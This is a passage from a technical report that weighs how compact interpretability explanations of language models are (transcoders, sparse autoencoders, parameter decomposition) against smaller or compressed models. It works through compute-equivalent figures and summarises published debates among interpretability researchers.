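The message with vectors can replace the layer, with some error, but is more than eight times as long. Without the vectors, the message is about a third as long as the layer, but nobody has shown that such a list reproduces what the layer computes. The existing evidence is discouraging, because the small transformer that Turner and colleagues pruned already performed badly at a density of 1 per cent, and ten connections out of a possible 25,000 is a density of 0.04 per cent.

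The vectors should count because every measurement of a transcoder's accuracy uses them. One could argue for leaving them out, since a person reads only the labels and connections, but that would wrongly combine the accuracy of the long message with the length of the short one. The last row is for exact outputs, which also require the layer itself.

For all of GPT-2 small, the ratio is lower because transcoders replace only the MLPs. Twelve labelled transcoders plus the original attention weights and embeddings take about 4.3 billion bits, compared with one billion for the network (own arithmetic). The message without vectors is harder to extend to the whole network, because attention weights act on the residual stream, which the receiver can't reconstruct without the latents' vectors. The sender would have to rewrite every attention head as connections between latents too.

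### More connections and coarser rounding

The message stays short only if each latent needs few connections. For the next table, I calculated lengths in millions of bits while varying the number of connections per latent and the number of bits for each weight, vector entry or connection strength.

| Bits per number | Layer | Transcoder and labels | List, 10 connections | List, 50 connections | List, 600 connections |
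|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 151.0 | 1,236.6 | 19.5 | 66.1 | 707 |
| 8 | 37.7 | 315.0 | 13.5 | 36.1 | 347 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 161.4 | 12.5 | 31.1 | 287 |
| 2 | 9.4 | 84.6 | 12.0 | 28.6 | 257 |

In Turner and colleagues' sample, about 600 connections per latent accounted for 90 per cent of the total helpfulness. At 8 bits, a list of connections at that density is nine times as long as the layer. A better code for the positions would shorten the list to about 230 million bits, still six times as long as the layer (own arithmetic).

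Coarser rounding shortens the layer more than the lists. A weight in the layer needs no address, so halving its precision halves its length. Each connection in a list takes 14.6 bits to identify its source, however coarsely its strength is rounded, and the labels don't shrink either. At 2 bits per number, even the list with ten connections is longer than the layer. Coding the English in the labels at 5 bits per token would save 5.3 million bits, making that list shorter than the layer again, but only by about 3 million bits (own arithmetic).

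### Compressed weights and smaller models

A layer at 8 bits per weight is also a weak baseline, because nobody has tried to compress it. As with the direct code for activations, the baseline should be allowed the same error as the explanation. The ten-connection list takes as many bits as the original layer would at 2.9 bits per weight. Engineers often run large language models with weights rounded to 4 bits, so 2.9 is not far below ordinary practice. It would be easy to measure how well GPT-2 small works with one layer at 3 bits.

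Pruning the layer gives a length similar to that of the ten-connection list. If half of the layer's weights can be set to zero, one bit per weight marks whether it remains, and 4 bits store each remaining value. The layer then takes 14.2 million bits, compared with 12.5 million for the list at the same precision (own arithmetic, with an invented density). A narrower MLP trained from scratch, with about 1,100 neurons instead of 3,072, is as long as the ten-connection list at 8 bits per weight (own arithmetic). To count as good compression, the list would have to imitate the original layer better than the best MLP of that width.

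None of these alternatives explains anything, and a person would rather read the list. They matter because the claim being tested is that the explanation is short. A readable description is worth having even if an unreadable one is shorter. But if the unreadable one is much shorter at the same accuracy, readability requires many extra bits, and the comparison shows how many.

### The training-compute curve

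To compare an explanation with a smaller model, we need to know what reduction in model size corresponds to a given rise in loss. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) discusses this in a written dialogue. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, AI safety researchers, argue the sceptical side, and Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defends the field.

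Researchers often report loss recovered, the share of the loss gap between an ablated and an intact model that an explanation closes. The sceptics objected that most of this gap is easy to close. GPT-2 small already closes most of the gap between an ablated model and GPT-4, so an explanation of GPT-4 could recover most of the loss without covering anything that GPT-4 does better than GPT-2. They proposed measuring an explanation's compute equivalent, which is the training compute an ordinary model needs to reach the explained model's absolute loss.

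In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, the sceptics estimate that a model recovering less than 98 per cent of GPT-4's advantage over a simple word-frequency model would be no better than GPT-3.5. They wanted to check the numbers, but thought explanations of large models would need to recover about 99 per cent. The best explanation Nanda could offer at the time was of a single attention head that suppresses copying in GPT-2 small. It accounted for 77 per cent of the head's effect on the loss, or 30 to 40 per cent in a more specific version.

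Nanda found the argument compelling but wasn't convinced that 99 per cent is necessary. He suspected that GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 comes from a few crucial places rather than from being slightly better everywhere, so an explanation might cover those places and still have a mediocre average. He also pointed out that substitution can itself damage a model. For example, replacing one head's output with its average changes the scale of the normalisation and may remove something that another head would have cancelled. The sceptics answered that such damage most naturally means the explanation is wrong in some important way. The compute equivalent can't settle this disagreement, because it is still an average over all text.

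A published scaling law makes the standard concrete. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls roughly in proportion to training compute raised to the power −0.05, when the model's size suits the compute. If L₀ is the original model's loss and L the explained model's, then

compute equivalent = (L₀ / L)²⁰

Suppose the original model has a loss of 3.0 nats and the ablated one a loss of 7.0. If the explanation recovers 95 per cent of the gap, the explained model's loss is 3.2. The ratio 3.0/3.2 is 0.9375, and its twentieth power is 0.275. The last column of the table estimates the size of an ordinary model with the same loss, using the same paper's law for model size, which has an exponent of −0.076. The losses are invented, and the arithmetic is this report's own.

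| Loss recovered (per cent) | Loss | Compute equivalent (per cent) | Size of an ordinary model with equal loss (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 3.04 | 77 | 84 |
| 98 | 3.08 | 59 | 71 |
| 95 | 3.20 | 28 | 43 |
| 90 | 3.40 | 8 | 19 |
| 80 | 3.80 | 0.9 | 4 |

If an explanation of a whole model recovers 95 per cent of the loss, it would therefore have to take fewer bits than 43 per cent of the weights. Otherwise, training a smaller model could give the same loss in fewer bits.

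### Measured compute equivalents

The best-known figure dates from 2024, when Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the activations at one layer of GPT-4 with the output of an SAE with 16 million latents. The resulting model performed only as well as one trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's training compute. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites this result.

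Bushnaq and colleagues knew of no one who had reported this measure for another method. However, Paulo and Belrose used nearly the same measure when they compared their rewritten Pythia model with earlier stages of Pythia's training. They got 25 per cent for their transcoder and 10 to 15 per cent for predictions from labels.

Figures from different models are hard to compare. The skip transcoder that Paulo and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M raised the loss by 0.73 per cent, which would be a compute equivalent of 86 per cent by the formula above (own arithmetic). Paulo and Belrose's similar transcoder reached only 25 per cent when measured on the model's actual training curve. This is probably because Pythia-160M saw far more text than is efficient for a model of its size, so the later part of its training hardly lowered the loss. On such a flat curve, a tiny rise in loss corresponds to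 losing most of the training compute. Bushnaq and colleagues give the same caution about comparing their own result with GPT-4's.

In 2024 Greenblatt offered to bet against a more demanding version of the test. He doubted that mild improvements to SAEs would let researchers explain model components well enough to recover more than 75 per cent of the training compute. His version requires short explanations that people can understand, such as labels, so a reconstruction that uses the dictionary's vectors doesn't qualify. It then estimates how well the model would perform if every component were explained equally well. Of the figures above, only the 10 to 15 per cent from labels comes close to meeting these requirements, but that experiment still kept the decoder and replaced only one layer.

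### The network alone or with its data

In all these comparisons, the weights are the thing being described. Lee Sharkey questioned that choice in 2024, when several people responded to his research agenda on sparse descriptions of networks.

Greenblatt argued that a full explanation of a network's behaviour will probably be about as long as the network. A ten-terabyte model would need a ten-terabyte manual, or about ten million books the length of *Moby-Dick*. Human concepts might shorten the manual a hundredfold, and a program might write out passages only when someone asks for them. In the running example, a hundredfold reduction would leave about 377,000 bits for the layer, or 15 bits for each of the 25,000 latents, which is slightly less than one token of label text (own arithmetic). An explanation that short could not include a separate label for each latent.

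Sharkey found Greenblatt's estimate reasonable and expected AI systems to do most of the reading. He also thought the required accuracy depends on the purpose. Checking a model for deception might involve explaining only 0.0001 per cent of it, while other uses would require explaining nearly all of it. Greenblatt accepted this as a plausible plan, but wanted people to acknowledge that "sparse" and "short" don't mean small in absolute terms.

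Another critic, apparently the researcher Erik Jenner, asked in what sense SAEs shorten anything. An SAE has fewer active units per input, but more units in total and a higher loss. If having few active units were enough, the best dictionary would be a useless one with one latent per input. And if a higher loss is acceptable, one can train a smaller model.

Sharkey answered that the description should cover the network together with its dataset. In superposition, a network can perform different computations depending on which concepts are present, so its weights alone aren't enough to show what it does. A description that includes the data records which parts of the network each input uses. A dictionary with one latent per input is a poor description because it grows in proportion to the data, whereas a good one reuses the same circuits in new combinations. A smaller model that performed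 equally well would probably use more superposition, so its description with the data would be about as long as the larger model's. Sharkey agreed that SAEs give a longer description of the network alone than neurons do.

This reply explains why a smaller network needn't be easier to understand. It doesn't fully answer the critic, because his smaller model only has to match the explained model, which performs worse than the original. The critic also objected that the argument depends on the terms "parts", "active" and "compress", which had not been defined. He suggested three ways to make the argument precise: measure the shortest program that outputs the network and data, the number of parameters in a graph of linear maps, or the number of edges in a circuit that approximates the network on the data. He thought SAEs had the best chance by the third measure, if the connections between latents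 turn out to be sparse, but doubted that they would beat even the original network, let alone a pruned one. Sharkey conceded that he had no formal definition.

Another commenter objected that the dataset adds only a constant factor to the length, because efficient training uses perhaps 20 tokens per parameter. Sharkey replied that the length grows with the product of the dataset's size and the network's, since a full record includes how every input interacts with the weights. Both are right, because the commenter's point applies to a code that sends only the weights and the text, while Sharkey's applies to one that also writes out the interactions. At 20 tokens per parameter, a network the size of GPT-2 small would have 2.5 billion training tokens. If the text takes 5 bits per token, the weights and the text together take about 13 billion bits, and a receiver who can run the network can work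 out everything else. Listing the active latents of one layer on the same text at 1,405 bits per token would take 3.5 trillion bits, 260 times as many (own arithmetic).

Sharkey's target therefore favours SAEs only if the receiver can't run the network or gains nothing from running it. That is a reasonable assumption about a human reader. It means the measure has to include the receiver's work, as proof length does, as well as the number of bits. The commenter who raised the constant factor proposed formal proof as the missing definition of an explanation.

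### Latents that describe the data

Another risk of describing the network together with its data is that an SAE may find regularities in the data that the network doesn't use. Lucius Bushnaq illustrates this in a comment on the dialogue by Greenblatt and colleagues with an imagined model that draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers turn the request into fifty numbers for attributes such as furriness, size and tail length, and the next thirty layers draw the animal using only these numbers.

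The drawing layers have no variable for giraffes. Setting the fifty numbers to suitable values would make the model draw a unicorn, even if its training data contained none. An SAE trained on the later layers would still probably find latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger one might add "fat giraffe". Bushnaq argues that good variables for computation combine freely, as temperature and volume do in physics, and can all be in use at once. Sparse latents don't combine this way, because one animal's presence rules out nearly all the others, so they carry redundant information that a network would compress away.

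Which description is shorter depends on whether we describe the activations or the network. Suppose there are 1,000 animals and each number takes 7 bits. Reporting one active animal latent and its strength takes 17 bits, whereas reporting the fifty numbers takes 350. We would therefore choose the animals under a criterion that leaves out the dictionary, such as the one Ayonrinde and colleagues use to choose an SAE. But at a width of 768, the decoder vectors take 6.1 million bits for 1,000 animals and only 0.3 million for the fifty numbers (own arithmetic), so describing the network with animals takes more bits and also misses the unicorn.

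The commenter nostalgebraist replied that a language model differs from the animal-drawing model because it has a huge number of tasks but performs roughly one at a time. A code with separate variables for every task would be enormous. It would also be wasteful, because it could express nonsense such as an animal's height combined with the mood of a Latin verb. A network saves space by reusing the same coordinates for different tasks. The variables within one task may be dense, but they are sparse over the whole dataset because most tasks are absent most of the time. In that case, SAEs could separate the tasks.

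The reply also depends on the dictionary being small. A dictionary of 25,000 latents has room for 500 tasks at 50 latents each, but only 25 tasks at 1,000 latents each (own arithmetic). This lack of room would push the SAE towards the fifty variables. But researchers keep enlarging their dictionaries, which weakens the pressure. If the SAE then moved towards latents like "fat giraffe", we would expect latents to split in larger dictionaries, as they do.

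In an early test of whether SAE latents reflect only the data, Samuel Marks and two colleagues randomised the weights of Pythia-70M and trained SAEs on its MLPs. The most interesting latents responded to single tokens, and most others were active on more than 10 per cent of tokens with no obvious pattern. When they kept the trained embeddings, some latents responded to a few related words, such as "make", "makes" and "making". The SAEs for the trained model looked much better. This is evidence that SAEs pick up something the network has learned, although Heap and colleagues later found that labelling scores didn't separate trained from random networks in larger models. Neither test fully answers Bushnaq's objection. In his example, training causes the later layers to carry enough information to identify a giraffe, even though they don't use "giraffe" as a variable.

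### Decomposing the weights

Bushnaq and Sharkey later worked together on attribution-based parameter decomposition, a method that divides up a network's weights instead of its activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method and derived its goals from the minimum description length principle. The method treats all the weights as one long vector and splits it into a sum of vectors of the same length, called parameter components. The components should add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on any input, and each should be as simple as possible.

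This supplies the definitions that were missing from the 2024 exchange. The parts are vectors of weights, and a part is active if the network needs it for the input at hand. Training works as follows:

1. Run the original network on an input and use gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output.
2. Add up only the components that contribute most, run the network with these reduced weights, and train the components so that its output matches the original's.
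3. Penalise the difference between the sum of all components and the original weights.
4. Penalise active components whose matrices have high rank or extend over more layers than necessary.

The aim is to minimise the description length of the components active on each input, averaged over the training data. A fact such as "the sky is blue" could then be a single component even if it involved neurons in several layers.

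Braun and colleagues tested the method on three toy models whose mechanisms they knew. One stores more concepts than it has dimensions, one computes more functions than it has neurons, and the third spreads such functions over several layers. The method recovered the mechanisms of all three with small errors. But it doesn't scale well, because every component is as large as the whole network, so a full list of a hundred unrestricted components would be a hundred times as long as the weights.

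Bushnaq and colleagues used smaller parts and applied the method to a whole language model. They write each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents, each the product of one column vector and one row vector, plus a remainder. A separate network estimates the causal importance g of every subcomponent on every token, from 0 to 1. During training, each subcomponent is multiplied by a mask between g and 1, and the output is required to stay the same. The mask can therefore take any value from 0 to 1 when g is 0, but it must be 1 when g is 1.

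Some of the masks are random, and an adversarial search chooses others to do as much damage as possible. The requirement is this strict because two subcomponents can cancel each other. Removing both then changes nothing, but removing either one alone changes the output, so a method that only removed them together would wrongly classify both as unimportant.

The model has 67 million parameters, four layers, a width of 768 and 3,072 neurons per MLP, so each MLP layer has the same shape as the one in the running example. Of 38,912 subcomponents, 9,972 remained in use after training, and an average of 205 were active per token across all four layers. The table gives the loss without the remainders for several choices of mask. The share of the model's improvement over uniform guessing is this report's own calculation.

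| Masks | Loss | Improvement over guessing kept (per cent) | Compute equivalent (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100 | 100 |
| All subcomponents on | 2.72 | 99.9 | 82.4 |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 98.4 | 26.9 |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 97.2 | 11.8 |
| Importance values used as masks | 2.99 | 96.6 | 9.4 |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 96.2 | 8.0 |

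The measurements in the last two columns illustrate the sceptics' point. A model that keeps 96 per cent of the improvement performs about as well as one trained with 8 per cent of the compute.

We can learn little about the explanation from the 82 per cent figure, because it comes from running all the subcomponents, which together are nearly the original weights. The random masks also leave many unneeded subcomponents partly on. The fairest figure for a short explanation is 11.8 per cent, since it uses only the 205 or so subcomponents that the method identifies as active. That is about the same as the 10 per cent for GPT-4, but here the method decomposed every layer of the model instead of replacing the activations at one layer.

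The decomposition is also much shorter than a transcoder. A subcomponent of an attention matrix has 1,536 numbers, and a subcomponent of an MLP matrix has 3,840. The 9,972 subcomponents in use therefore contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, depending on how many belong to MLPs. The matrices they describe have 28 million weights, so the decomposition is between about half and 1.4 times as long as the original. Even so, by the scaling law for model size, an ordinary model about a third as large would reach the same loss of 2.94 (own arithmetic).

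Stating which subcomponents are active takes about 1,440 bits per token for the whole model. To work this out for new text, a receiver needs the network that estimates importance, which has about 540 million weights by its published dimensions, eight times as many as the model under study (own arithmetic). The receiver can run the decomposed model without this network by leaving every subcomponent on, but then can't tell from the message which parts matter on which input.

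Bushnaq and colleagues also compared their method with transcoders that replaced all four MLPs of the same model. The decomposition raised the loss less for the same number of active units or active parameters. But the transcoders had learned to reconstruct activations, while the decomposition had learned to preserve the model's output. When both kinds of method trained on the same objectives, the decomposition no longer did better in every comparison, though it did better on tests that differed from its training. Its units also split less as the dictionary grew. However, its subcomponents can still interact nonlinearly because the neurons remain in place.

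Explanations of single inputs can together explain the network only if each one holds regardless of what the inactive parts are doing. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by running the adversarial search for longer. The divergence between the original and masked models' predictions was 0.83 nats after 20 steps and 25 nats after 160. They don't think complete robustness is desirable, but they describe the decomposition as clearly not robust to searches of that length.
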